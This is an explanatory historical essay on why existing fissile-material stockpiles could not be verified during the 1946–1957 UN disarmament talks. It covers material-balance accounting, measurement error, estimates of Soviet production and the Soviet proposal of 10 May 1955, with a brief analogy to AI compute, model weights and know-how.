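# Unaccountable fissile stockpiles and the 1955 collapse of nuclear disarmament talks

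## Bomb material, the disarmament talks and the question of hidden stocks

From 1946 to 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and a handful of other governments negotiated at the United Nations over nuclear disarmament. For most of that time both sides professed the same final aim, the elimination of all nuclear weapons from all states. They never agreed on a treaty, and most of the reasons were political. A more technical reason was that inspectors could count the bombs a state handed over under such a treaty, but could not show that it had kept none back.

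In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union each said that no inspection could guarantee finding all the weapons, or all the bomb material, already made. The United States then stopped proposing elimination and turned to measures that would give warning of surprise attack and to limits on future production. By December, diplomats commonly knew of the difficulty. Australia's delegate, Sir Percy Spender, said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955) that any control body would have to keep rigorous accounts of nuclear material, but that nobody had devised an inspection method that could discover how much a state had produced in the past.

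### Fissile material, stock and flow

The hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain is its fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In documents from the 1950s, it is called "fissionable material". In the chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei.

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. American plants of the period mostly did this by pumping a gaseous uranium compound through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. Each pass raised the share very little, so the plants repeated the step thousands of times, until uranium-235 made up about 90 per cent of the product.

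Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so states make it in reactors. Uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays over several days. Workers then take out the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically.

A bomb needs little uranium-235 or plutonium. In 2014 the US government declassified the fact that 52.5 kg of uranium-235 is sufficient for a gun-type weapon, the simplest design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The decision appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapon Declassification Decisions, 2011-2015*. Uranium is so dense that this amount fills less than three litres. Implosion weapons, which use conventional explosives to squeeze the material, need less. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, a ball about nine centimetres across. Both materials also decay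 too slowly to help an inspector. Half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer.

Inspectors have a fair chance of tracking the fissile material a state is making now (the flow), because reactors and enrichment plants are big, few in number and hard to disguise, and a team posted at the plant can measure what comes out. Material the state has already made (the stock) is harder to find, because it can sit in any vault or barracks that the inspectors have no reason to visit.

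The American weapons stockpile can be calculated from yearly production and retirement figures. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 1,703 weapons for 1954. During 1955 the United States built 806 more and retired 87, which leaves 2,422, the total listed for 1955. The same calculation works for every year back to 1946, because the United States has published all the figures. An inspector doing the same for another country's bomb material would have to start with the first kilogram produced, rely on that country's own records, and carry each year's measurement error into the total.

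Even the American total covers only weapons, not the material in them. According to the Department of Energy, retirement is an accounting change in which a weapon leaves the stockpile for conversion, modification or eventual disassembly. The weapon is no longer counted, but its plutonium and uranium still exist.

### The arsenals in 1946, 1950 and 1955

| Year | US weapons | US total yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons (estimates) |
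|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |

The American columns are official. The Soviet column rests on outside estimates, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cautions that, because of secrecy, all historical series of this kind are estimates. Published counts disagree even for the United States. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives stockpiles of 11, 369 and 3,057 for the same three years. Its 1955 figure differs from the official one by 635 weapons, about three times the estimated Soviet arsenal. The official series is the better guide because its yearly builds and retirements add up, but a gap this large is a reason for caution when estimating another country's stock.

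The other side's negotiators had no such figures. The American government did not release its totals for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013).

### From the Baruch Plan to the Subcommittee

When the talks began, the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons, a stock of nine bombs. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mining. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he preferred ownership to inspection alone because if only the Authority could run such plants, any plant in other hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to argue about its purpose. Violators would face punishment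 that no great power could veto.

This plan was for controlling the production of new material, and Baruch said little about existing stocks. He proposed that once the control system was working, states would stop making bombs, existing bombs would be "disposed of pursuant to the terms of the treaty", and the Authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. He did not explain how other states would check that the United States had disposed of everything, an omission that was easy to overlook when there were only nine bombs in the world.

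The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with prohibition before control. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and provide for the destruction of existing stores, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported to Washington (Smith, 1946). The two governments argued about which should come first for the next eight years.

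Stalin probably would not have accepted any version. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin did approve a Soviet call for permanent international control in November 1946, after his foreign minister, Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not addressing the subject. In December the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto any further action in the Security Council.

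Nogee (1960), in *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, traces the decline from there. The Atomic Energy Commission reported an impasse in May 1948 and concluded in July 1949 that more discussion would serve no useful purpose. One month later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Its delegates walked out in January 1950, and the Korean War ended what was left of the talks. In January 1952 the General Assembly set up a single Disarmament Commission to cover both nuclear and conventional arms, but it made no progress either. American policy had hardly changed. A 1951 State Department paper kept the UN control plan, which grew out of Baruch's, as the basis for any atomic agreement until somebody devised a better one.

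The United States exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1953. In November 1953 the General Assembly suggested that the powers principally involved should meet in private. The Soviet delegate abstained, which Nogee notes was the first time since 1946 that Moscow had not voted against an Assembly resolution on disarmament. On 19 April 1954 the Disarmament Commission created a Subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. It met in private, on the understanding that the verbatim record would eventually become public.

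### The Anglo-French memorandum

The Subcommittee held its first 19 meetings in London between 13 May and 22 June 1954. The United States opened with a working paper on the rights and powers of international control organs, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* dates to 25 May. On 11 June Britain and France tabled the document that mattered most, a memorandum on the order in which disarmament should happen. Selwyn Lloyd, Minister of State at the Foreign Office, described its three phases to the House of Commons, as Hansard (1954) records:

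1. The powers set up the control organ and put its officers in position.
2. States carry out half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons.
3. States carry out the other half of the conventional cuts and eliminate nuclear weapons altogether.

The control organ would decide when one phase ended and the next began. Lloyd's successor, Anthony Nutting, told the House the following year that, within the third phase, elimination would start only after all the conventional cuts were complete (Hansard, 1955). This order suited the West, which relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. It also meant that states would keep their nuclear stocks until the end, after inspectors had already worked through two phases.

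The Soviet delegate refused to discuss it. He wanted an immediate, unsupervised ban on the use of nuclear weapons, then agreement on total prohibition and one-third cuts in the great powers' forces, all taking effect at the same time as the "establishment" of a control organ. Lloyd complained that by "establishment" the delegate meant only the start of negotiations about what the organ would do.

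When Members of Parliament then questioned Lloyd, in June 1954, Philip Noel-Baker asked whether the government was satisfied that abolition was technically practicable. Lloyd conceded that the years since 1946 had made a prohibition "very much more difficult" to enforce than it would have been under the Baruch Plan. He still stood by the offer and said that Britain would write it into a treaty, but he did not say what the control organ would do about material made before its officers arrived.

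On 30 September 1954 Andrei Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union would now negotiate on the basis of the Anglo-French memorandum. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, date the post-Stalin shift in Soviet policy to this speech, because it dropped the old demand for a ban regardless of conventional cuts or control. On 4 November the Assembly voted unanimously to resume the talks.

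There was less agreement than the vote suggested. On 18 February 1955 the Soviet news agency TASS published a call for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, a freeze on conventional forces and military budgets, and a world disarmament conference. This was almost the same as the earlier Soviet position, and when the Subcommittee reconvened on 25 February Gromyko insisted on discussing it first. On 10 May the Soviet Union unexpectedly proposed a far more accommodating plan.

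### What collapsed in 1955

The "collapse" of 1955 refers here to the end of the joint Western offer of comprehensive disarmament, which included the elimination of nuclear weapons. The offer ended that September, when Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, entered a reservation by which the United States neither withdrew nor reaffirmed its earlier positions. The talks continued, and the Subcommittee, which held five series of meetings in all, submitted its last report on 6 September 1957.

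The United States' allies did not all follow it at once. A staged disarmament plan from April 1956, recorded in Hansard (1956), opens with a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in defence against aggression. In the Disarmament Commission's records for the same year (United Nations, 1956), a speaker defends the Anglo-French plan and complains that it is now the Soviet government that has dropped nuclear disarmament from its programme. But a plan for elimination without American support offered Moscow little, since the United States owned most of the bombs. By 1957 the United States was seeking a safeguarded first step, which Stassen called a "partial agreement" in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*.

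### The irreversibility point

An irreversibility point is the moment after which nobody can show that a stock is gone, even if its owner agrees to give it up. The owner can still melt down its bomb cores or dilute its uranium, but it has no way to convince others that it has done so with the whole stock.

That point depends partly on how much hidden material the other side can tolerate. Baruch made an early attempt at a threshold in his speech, saying that presumably no nation would think of starting a war with only one bomb. To apply that standard, suppose for illustration that inspectors can account for 99 per cent of an arsenal. The missing one per cent of the American stock would have been a tenth of a bomb in 1946 and 24 bombs in 1955, more than twice the entire 1946 arsenal. For the Soviet Union in 1955, it would have been two bombs. On these figures, Moscow had more to fear from a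 small percentage error than Washington did, although neither government knew the other's total well enough to make the calculation.

The example also suggests that the chance disappeared gradually. As the stock grew, the tolerable error became a smaller share of it, until no inspector could promise that degree of accuracy. That point need not be permanent. Spender said in 1955 that nobody had *yet* devised a method for discovering past production, and a better method would move the point later or remove it.

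AI developers accumulate three stocks that raise the same question. The first is compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Like fissile material, chips are physical and come from a small number of specialised plants. The second is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and making another copy uses up nothing. The third is know-how, the practical knowledge of how to build and train such systems, much of which engineers carry in their heads. In 1946, Baruch wanted the Authority to hold the know-how of atomic energy, but his plan had no means of taking it back from the people who already had it.

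## Why past production cannot be counted exactly

Accountants who track fissile material compare what should be in an inventory, according to the records, with what staff can find and measure there. The comparison is the material balance:

unaccounted material = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant opens the year with 40 kg of plutonium, takes in 200 kg and sends out 190 kg. According to its books, it should now hold 50 kg. Staff halt processing, measure all the plutonium they can find and get 48 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear plants, calls this figure the inventory difference.

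Whether the 2 kg gap is a concern depends on the type of plant. Sealed containers in a store only need to be counted, so the gap should be zero. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* treats any other result as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. A plant that dissolves, melts or machines the material has to measure it in bulk, so some gap is normal. Staff there combine the measurement errors in all four terms to calculate how large a gap those errors alone could produce.

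For a country's whole history, the opening inventory is zero and the receipts are everything it has made or acquired. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter 1998) gives the American plutonium figures in this form. By the mid-1990s the United States had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes. It had removed an estimated 9.1 tonnes, mostly through waste, nuclear tests and use in reactors, and it measured 99.5 tonnes in stock. That leaves 2.8 tonnes unaccounted for, most or all of which Fetter attributes to errors in measurement, records and estimates. Britain, by contrast, has 290 kg more plutonium than its records imply, a surplus of about 9 per cent, according to Acton (2009), a set of lecture slides. Theft cannot produce a surplus, so the British figures show how inaccurate honest records can be.

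A government that meant to cheat could make its accounts balance exactly by understating its production by the amount it wanted to keep, or by recording that amount as waste or as material used up in tests. Inspectors can catch this only if they have their own estimate of what the country produced. The country can then hide only as much as the uncertainty in that estimate allows.

### Where the gaps come from

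Production is the largest term in a country's balance, and for plutonium operators must first calculate it, because they cannot weigh plutonium while it is scattered through tonnes of reactor fuel. They work out the amount from the heat the reactor has given off, which they can calculate from the flow of cooling water and its rise in temperature. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) describes the first Soviet production reactor, which had a design power of 100 megawatts and made about 0.1 kg of plutonium a day, or one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. If the flow meter reads 3 per cent high, the records will show 3 per cent more plutonium than the reactor made, and the excess will later look like missing material.

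Production is harder for outsiders to estimate, because they also need to know at what power the reactor ran and for how long. At its design rate, the first Soviet reactor would have made about 36 kg of plutonium a year. In 1949 it made only 19 kg, because cooling water kept leaking into the graphite core and workers spent about three months replacing the channel linings. From 1950 to 1954 it ran at about 180 megawatts and made some 58 kg a year. An analyst who knew only the design power would have guessed almost double the true output for 1949 and less than two-thirds of the true output for 1950 to 1954.

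When workers separate plutonium from used fuel, a little stays behind at every step. Fetter lists metal scraps, liquid solutions, and powder lining the pipes, ventilation ducts and glove boxes (sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material). These residues are hard to measure in place. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission records, one American plant assumed, without measuring, that 16.7 kg of plutonium was stuck in its equipment, nearly three times the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. When the regulator objected, the company replied that a measuring system would take months to develop and would be too imprecise to meet the terms of its licence. In January 1975 the regulator raised the permitted error to 5 kg.

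Fissile material in waste is even harder to count, because plants have little reason to measure carefully what they throw away. According to Fetter, the United States estimated that it had lost nearly 3.4 tonnes of plutonium to waste, but it also estimated that the waste contained 3.9 tonnes. It did not measure how much highly enriched uranium went into the waste streams, and it kept imprecise records of each product stream's enrichment.

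Gaps and errors in old records add to the uncertainty. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* points to gaps in American record-keeping during the first 25 years of weapons production. Fetter suspects that Russian and Chinese records are much less reliable, and that Soviet managers may have adjusted their records to meet production quotas. Even careful plant operators often did not record what an inspector would later want to know, because they did not need that information to make bombs.

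### Random errors and biases

If measurement errors are random, a longer production history makes the total more reliable in percentage terms, because high and low readings tend to cancel out. Suppose a country makes 10,000 kg of plutonium in 2,500 batches of 4 kg, and each measurement is typically off by 5 per cent, or 0.2 kg, in either direction. When *n* independent errors have a typical size *s*, the typical error in their sum is *s*√*n*, because the squares of the errors add up rather than the errors themselves. Here that is 0.2 × √2,500 = 10 kg, or 0.1 per cent of the total. With four times as many batches, the error in kilograms would double, but as a share of output it would halve.

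Unlike random errors, a bias does not cancel out across batches. If the instrument always reads 5 per cent low, every batch adds another 0.2 kg to the error. After 2,500 batches the error is 500 kg, and it remains 5 per cent of output however long production lasts. Even a 1 per cent bias would produce an error of 100 kg in this example, ten times the random error. For a large stock, biases therefore matter far more than random errors. Recalibrating the instrument can remove a bias, but only if somebody still has the instrument or can measure the same material again.

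Estimates of Soviet production have the same problem. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, puts total Soviet output for weapons and related uses at 1,250 tonnes. He allows an error of 110 tonnes for uncertainty about how much enrichment work the plants did, and 40 tonnes for uncertainty about how much uranium-235 they left in the depleted uranium. He treats these errors as independent, so the combined error is √(110² + 40²), or 117 tonnes, which he rounds to 120. Without the uncertainty about depleted uranium, the error would still be 110 tonnes.

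### How many bombs the error could hide

Let *P* be a country's past production, *e* the relative uncertainty in the inspectors' estimate of it, and *m* the amount of material in one bomb. The country could hold back as much as *eP* without contradicting the inspectors' figures. Dividing by *m* gives the number of bombs it could make from that:

N = eP/m

If a country had produced 10,000 kg of plutonium and that total was uncertain by 5 per cent, it could hold back 500 kg, enough for 100 bombs at 5 kg each.

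Fetter thinks inspectors could estimate plutonium production to within perhaps 5 per cent if the records were complete and accurate, and he expects an error of at least several per cent for enriched uranium. An error of 5 per cent is a reasonable assumption, and for stocks of the 1990s it would equal enough material for about 5,000 bombs in the United States or Russia, about 100 in Britain, France or China, and about five in Israel or India.

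A worried neighbour has to consider *N*, but a government planning to cheat could rely on hiding much less, because a shortfall close to the edge of the margin would attract suspicion. Fetter and Oelrich (2010), in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, suggest that a cheat could be confident of hiding about one-fifth of the margin, or 1 per cent of production when the uncertainty is 5 per cent. In the illustrative case that is 20 bombs. They do not derive the one-fifth, and they assume that the cheat has destroyed or successfully falsified its records, so the figure is best read as a rough judgement.

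The formula also works in reverse. Suppose that other states could tolerate fewer than *K* hidden bombs. Setting *N* equal to *K* and solving for production gives the threshold at which a country has made enough material to hide that many:

P* = Km/e

At 5 kg per bomb, the thresholds are:

| Hidden bombs that would matter (K) | 1% uncertainty | 5% uncertainty | 10% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
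| 1 | 500 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |
| 10 | 5,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |
| 100 | 50,000 kg | 10,000 kg | 5,000 kg |

This threshold is the irreversibility point expressed in kilograms, and its date depends on *K*. If a country produces at a steady rate, it takes ten times as long to reach the threshold for 100 bombs as for ten. If its total doubles at regular intervals, it reaches the higher threshold only 3.3 doublings after the lower one. The American weapons count doubled about every 20 months between 1950 and 1955. If a stock of material grew at that pace, tolerating ten times as many bombs would delay the threshold by about five and a half years, and halving the inspectors' error would delay it by only 20 months.

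### The Soviet stock at the start of 1955

Washington doubted the Soviet stock, and Moscow never declared how much it had made. Diakov reconstructs plutonium output from historical documents and the memoirs of people who worked on the reactors. The first reactor produced the amounts given above, plus 16.5 kg in 1948. Three larger ones started in April 1950, April 1951 and September 1952, each designed to make about 100 kg a year. Adding these amounts gives a rough running total, which can go into the formula with 6 kg per bomb, the amount used in the Nagasaki bomb.

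| End of year | Soviet plutonium made to date | Bombs hidden at 5% uncertainty | Bombs hidden at 20% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 170 kg | 1 | 6 |
| 1951 | 400 kg | 3 | 13 |
| 1952 | 690 kg | 6 | 23 |
| 1953 | 1,040 kg | 9 | 35 |
| 1954 | 1,400 kg | 12 | 47 |

The total could be too high or too low. The third large reactor spent part of its early years making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons, which would lower the total. The operators gradually raised the power of all three reactors from their second year, which would raise it. Including a smaller heavy-water reactor that was left out would also raise it. Some of the plutonium was still in unprocessed fuel.

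Enriched uranium is harder to estimate for these years. Podvig gives the capacity of the early plants in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and his totals imply about 211 units for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. On that basis, the main complex in the Urals had made roughly one tonne by the end of 1954. But Podvig can date the opening of one plant only to 1952 or 1953, and of another only to 1954. Depending on those dates, the total could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.4 tonnes, excluding the output of a further complex in Siberia that had been running since July 1953. At 25 kg per bomb, a 5 per cent uncertainty in one tonne adds two hidden bombs and a 20 per cent uncertainty adds eight, bringing the combined totals to about 14 and 55.

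At these amounts per bomb, 1,400 kg of plutonium and a tonne of enriched uranium would make about 270 bombs. The outside estimate of the Soviet arsenal for 1955 is 200, so the figures are at least in the right range.

The 5 per cent column assumes that inspectors have complete, genuine records and free access to the plants. When the United States set out its doubts in March 1955, it had neither, nor did it have the documents and memoirs that Diakov used. Its uncertainty was probably well above 20 per cent. Hidden material can also yield more bombs as designs improve. Seventy kilograms of plutonium, 5 per cent of the 1954 total, would make about 12 bombs at 6 kg each, but 17 at the 4 kg that Fetter assumes for a modern weapon.

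### Finding a stored weapon

Accounting errors matter more because inspectors cannot easily find missing material. They can often find large installations, since a reactor gives off heat and a plant that separates plutonium releases radioactive gases that instruments can detect far downwind. A finished bomb or a can of metal produces no such heat or gases.

Fissile material emits little radiation because plutonium-239 and uranium-235 decay so slowly. Pure uranium-235 emits no high-energy gamma rays that would reliably escape from a weapon, and most of the neutrons from a plutonium weapon come from an impurity, plutonium-240. Fetter and Oelrich put the range at which instruments can detect an unshielded weapon at about 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 0.03 square kilometres. The Soviet Union covered more than 22 million square kilometres, so a complete search would have meant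 checking some 700 million circles. It would still have missed any well-shielded weapon, because shielding easily absorbs the radiation.

Inspectors can detect fissile material much better when they test a suspicious object directly, but they must already know which object to test. A portable generator can fire neutrons into it and split some of the atoms inside, and instruments then detect the extra neutrons and gamma rays. Shielding does little to prevent this, because it also absorbs the neutrons going in.

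Weapons are also small. Fetter and Oelrich write that the warhead of the American air-launched cruise missile is less than a metre long and weighs under 140 kg. They think a government willing to cut corners on safety could keep dozens in a house-sized building. Bombs of the early 1950s were much bulkier, but most of the bulk was casing and conventional explosive, and a state could hide the plutonium cores separately. Intelligence services have struggled to count even whole arsenals. The CIA's 1992 estimate of the Russian arsenal was 30,000 weapons, plus or minus 5,000. Russia's atomic energy minister later said that the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, which Fetter thinks casts doubt on the estimate.

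Maintenance might eventually reveal a hidden stock. Most modern weapons contain tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so the owner has to replace it. Fetter and Oelrich calculate that setting aside the tritium from 16 dismantled warheads would keep one hidden warhead working for another 50 years. Simpler designs without tritium need little or no maintenance, and unworked plutonium or uranium metal needs none. But turning the metal into bombs later would take many more skilled people than maintaining finished ones, any of whom might reveal the stock.

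Fetter and Oelrich consider an informant the surest way to find a secret stock. A treaty could help by offering rewards and protection to anyone who reported one. Even so, the US National Academies describe keeping existing weapons at a secret site and filing a false declaration as the most straightforward way to evade a ban. A cheating state would not have to build anything and would need to trust only a few people.

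### How many hidden bombs would matter

The choice of *K* is a military and political judgement. Fetter and Oelrich put the militarily significant number at between several dozen and one hundred weapons. The obvious reason to choose a lower number is that a single bomb could destroy a city and, if every other state had disarmed, none could retaliate in kind. Fetter and Oelrich argue that this overstates what a cheating state could achieve. To threaten anyone, it would have to reveal its bombs, and other states would then start rebuilding their own, which might take six months to two years. To gain anything lasting in that time, the cheating state would need dozens of weapons to stop the rebuilding and hold off conventional attack, and dozens more to cover losses and failures.

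Fetter and Oelrich cite about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear side prevailed in three-quarters of them, but in every case except Berlin in 1948 its conventional superiority is enough to explain the result. This is useful evidence against the idea that one or two bombs would let a government dictate terms. It is weaker evidence about a disarmed world, because the other nuclear powers had not given up their weapons in any of these crises. Fetter and Oelrich accept that the comparison is not proof.

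If *K* is 36 for the Soviet case, the threshold with full access and good records (5 per cent uncertainty) is 4,320 kg of plutonium, about three times what the Soviet Union had made by the end of 1954. With 20 per cent uncertainty, the threshold falls to 1,080 kg, which the Soviet Union passed around the beginning of 1954. On this fairly relaxed view of the danger, inspectors could still have verified elimination in 1955 if Moscow had opened its plants and archives, but probably not otherwise. If ten hidden bombs were already too many, Soviet production had passed even the full-cooperation threshold by the middle of 1954.

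This assumes that the other side keeps nothing. If it keeps an arsenal, it can tolerate a larger error. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden 55 bombs, the combined figure at 20 per cent uncertainty. If the United States had disarmed, those bombs would have been the only nuclear force in the world. If both sides had openly kept 2,422 weapons, the American total at the end of 1955, the hidden bombs would have made the Soviet force only about 2 per cent larger than declared. The United States could still have retaliated if enough of its weapons survived a first attack. A larger *K* means a larger *P\**, so an agreement that leaves each side with a substantial force can remain checkable long after elimination no longer is.

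Illegal weapons are harder to spot when a state is allowed to keep legal ones. Under a complete ban, any bomb that inspectors find is a violation. If a state is allowed a thousand, its guarded bunkers, transport convoys and trained crews are all legitimate, and an extra bomb looks like the rest. Fetter proposes giving every declared warhead a unique tag, so that an untagged one would be evidence of cheating, but inspectors would still have to find it.

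## The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

On 10 May 1955, the Soviet delegation in London presented a plan consisting of a political declaration, a two-stage disarmament programme and a separate statement on international control. In that statement, the Soviet government conceded that a state could make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out.

The declaration listed the main disputes of the Cold War and called for their early settlement. West Germany had joined NATO only days before, and the Soviet Union and its allies were about to sign the Warsaw Pact. Clemens and Griffiths report that settling these disputes was supposed to "create the requisite conditions" for a broad disarmament programme under international control. Even so, the programme had fixed dates, with the first stage in 1956 and the second in 1957.

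### The programme for 1956 and 1957

In the first stage, states would freeze their armed forces and military spending at 1954 levels. The five largest powers would then begin cutting their forces to ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. They would make half the cuts in 1956 and half in 1957. A world disarmament conference in early 1956 would set limits for smaller countries and settle many important details that the plan left open.

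States would stop making nuclear weapons at the start of the second stage. Once they had completed three-quarters of the conventional cuts, a total ban on using nuclear weapons would take effect, and they would destroy the weapons while making the last quarter of the cuts. For example, a country with 3 million troops and a ceiling of 1.5 million would discharge 750,000 in 1956 and another 375,000 in 1957 before the ban began. It would then have 1,875,000 troops and would have to scrap its whole nuclear arsenal while discharging the final 375,000.

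Even before the total ban took effect, the plan would have let a nuclear power use its weapons in self-defence only if the Security Council approved. Spender, the Australian delegate, listed this among the plan's unsatisfactory features in a United Nations debate that December. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, so a Western country under Soviet attack would have needed Soviet consent to reply with nuclear weapons. The Council would also have handled treaty violations, subject to the same veto.

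Under the proposal, the nuclear powers would stop testing in the first stage, under an international commission that reported to the General Assembly. No great power had proposed a test ban before. Other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion from its fallout and shock waves, so the test ban depended much less on inspectors inside a country than the rest of the plan did. Over the following year, Moscow came to argue that a test ban needed no special inspection machinery.

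The plan would also have closed all foreign military bases by the end of 1957, requiring American forces to withdraw across an ocean. Spender objected that closing the bases would destroy NATO and leave Soviet strength in Eastern Europe intact.

### The terms that came from Western papers

Most of the numbers in the Soviet plan came from Western proposals. The United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955) lists the papers annexed to the Subcommittee's report. The Soviet plan is fifteenth on the list, and ten of the fourteen papers before it are from Western delegations, including a Franco-British memorandum on armed forces and another on eliminating nuclear weapons. The table compares the positions that Clemens and Griffiths describe.

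| Issue | Western papers, March and April | Soviet position, March | Soviet plan, 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the five powers' forces | Fixed ceilings | Each cuts by one-third | Fixed ceilings |
| Base year for the freeze | 1954 | 1955 | 1954 |
| Nuclear ban | After all the conventional cuts; Britain and France then offered three-quarters | After half the cuts | After three-quarters |
| Control organ | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One, with growing powers |
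| Start of the next stage | When the control organ reports that the last one is complete | On a fixed schedule | On a fixed schedule |
| Inspectors' access | Wherever their duties require | Specified sites | Specified sites |

The change on force levels was a real concession. If one country has 4.5 million troops and another has 3 million, cutting each by a third leaves 3 million and 2 million, and the larger army keeps its lead. A common ceiling of 1.5 million removes that lead. Spender thought the one-third cut, combined with giving up nuclear weapons, would have left the Soviet Union with a permanent advantage.

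Moscow had wanted the nuclear ban to take effect halfway through the conventional cuts, while the West had wanted it to take effect at the end. On 19 April Britain and France proposed a compromise under which the ban would take effect once 75 per cent of the cuts were complete. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they had seen the Soviet response, as Soviet historians later stressed. When Moscow accepted the compromise in May, the United States had not committed itself to it.

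Moscow did not change its position on the last two rows of the table. The Western powers wanted inspectors in position before each stage began. They treated deadlines as tentative because the control organ would have to certify one stage before states went on to the next. Soviet negotiators called this a remnant of the Baruch Plan. Under the Soviet plan, inspectors would arrive as the stage began, and the next stage would start on its appointed date. Western negotiators complained that the process would run automatically, whether or not anyone had confirmed that states were disarming.

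Both sides promised inspectors "unrestricted access", but to different places. The Western text covered all the installations inspectors needed to see to do their work. The Soviet text covered the establishments subject to control, within the limits of the inspectors' functions, and somebody would have to specify those establishments beforehand. This difference might not matter much for a declared reactor, but it would be decisive for a hidden store, because a government hiding bombs would not list the building.

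### The control posts

During the first stage, the control organ would set up fixed posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. A government preparing to invade a neighbour has to assemble troops, tanks, fuel and ammunition, most of which must pass through a few transport centres. An observer at a junction could notice the traffic and warn other countries in time to react. The organ's powers would grow as the programme progressed.

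Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, doubted that the posts would even give reliable warning. In the December debate, he also argued that they could not establish whether a country was disarming. An inspector at a railway station might see a regiment leave without learning whether the government had disbanded or moved it. To check the reductions, Nutting said, inspectors would need to visit barracks, depots and arms factories, and the Soviet plan did not provide for such visits.

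The posts were even weaker against nuclear weapons. Observers at a junction would not see a bomb that stayed in storage, and a plutonium core could pass them in an ordinary lorry. A few bombers could attack without a large concentration of troops, although observers might see the aircraft being prepared if the airfield had a post. The posts monitored movements of large forces, so they had little to do with the danger that the Soviet government described in the same document.

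### What the Soviet government admitted

The statement on control argued that states distrusted each other and so would not let foreign inspectors into the factories and other facilities on which their security depended. An agreement that claimed to authorise such inspection "would create a false sense of security", because there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading control and organising "the clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons". The statement concluded that states had to build confidence first, and that control could widen as confidence grew.

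Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, repeated the point the next day at the conference that founded the Warsaw Pact. "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control," he said.

Strictly, the admission is about a state that signs the treaty, evades the inspectors and builds up a stock of bombs after signing. The sentence on clandestine manufacture does not mention that a state could also keep back part of what it had made legally before the treaty. Clemens and Griffiths nevertheless take the proposal as an acknowledgement that hidden nuclear stockpiles were an undeniable possibility.

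Their reading goes beyond the quoted words but follows from them. Finished bombs are easier to hide than a secret reactor or enrichment plant, so inspectors who could not be sure of finding the plant were even less likely to find the bombs. Moscow had therefore implicitly conceded the problem of old stocks, though it never set out the accounting difficulty as Spender did in December.

Greater trust, the Soviet remedy, could have helped with only one of the two problems. It might have persuaded governments to open their plants, where resident inspectors could then measure new production, but it would not have removed the errors from old production records. Even if the Soviet government had nothing to hide, other states would have had to accept its word for any material within the margin of error.

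### The gap that the plan left open

The Soviet government proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of 1957, even though it had explained that control could not prevent secret manufacture. Clemens and Griffiths call this an inner contradiction. They think Moscow hoped political settlements and control posts would improve relations until states either allowed unrestricted inspection, which Moscow never promised, or no longer felt they needed it.

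Brazil's delegate, de Freitas Valle, pointed out in December that the Soviet Union wanted to go ahead with a treaty that depended on effective controls and trust between states, even though it acknowledged that nobody had devised such controls and that the trust did not exist. He wanted to create trust and devise controls before drafting a detailed programme. He thought the 10 May proposals would be invaluable at that point.

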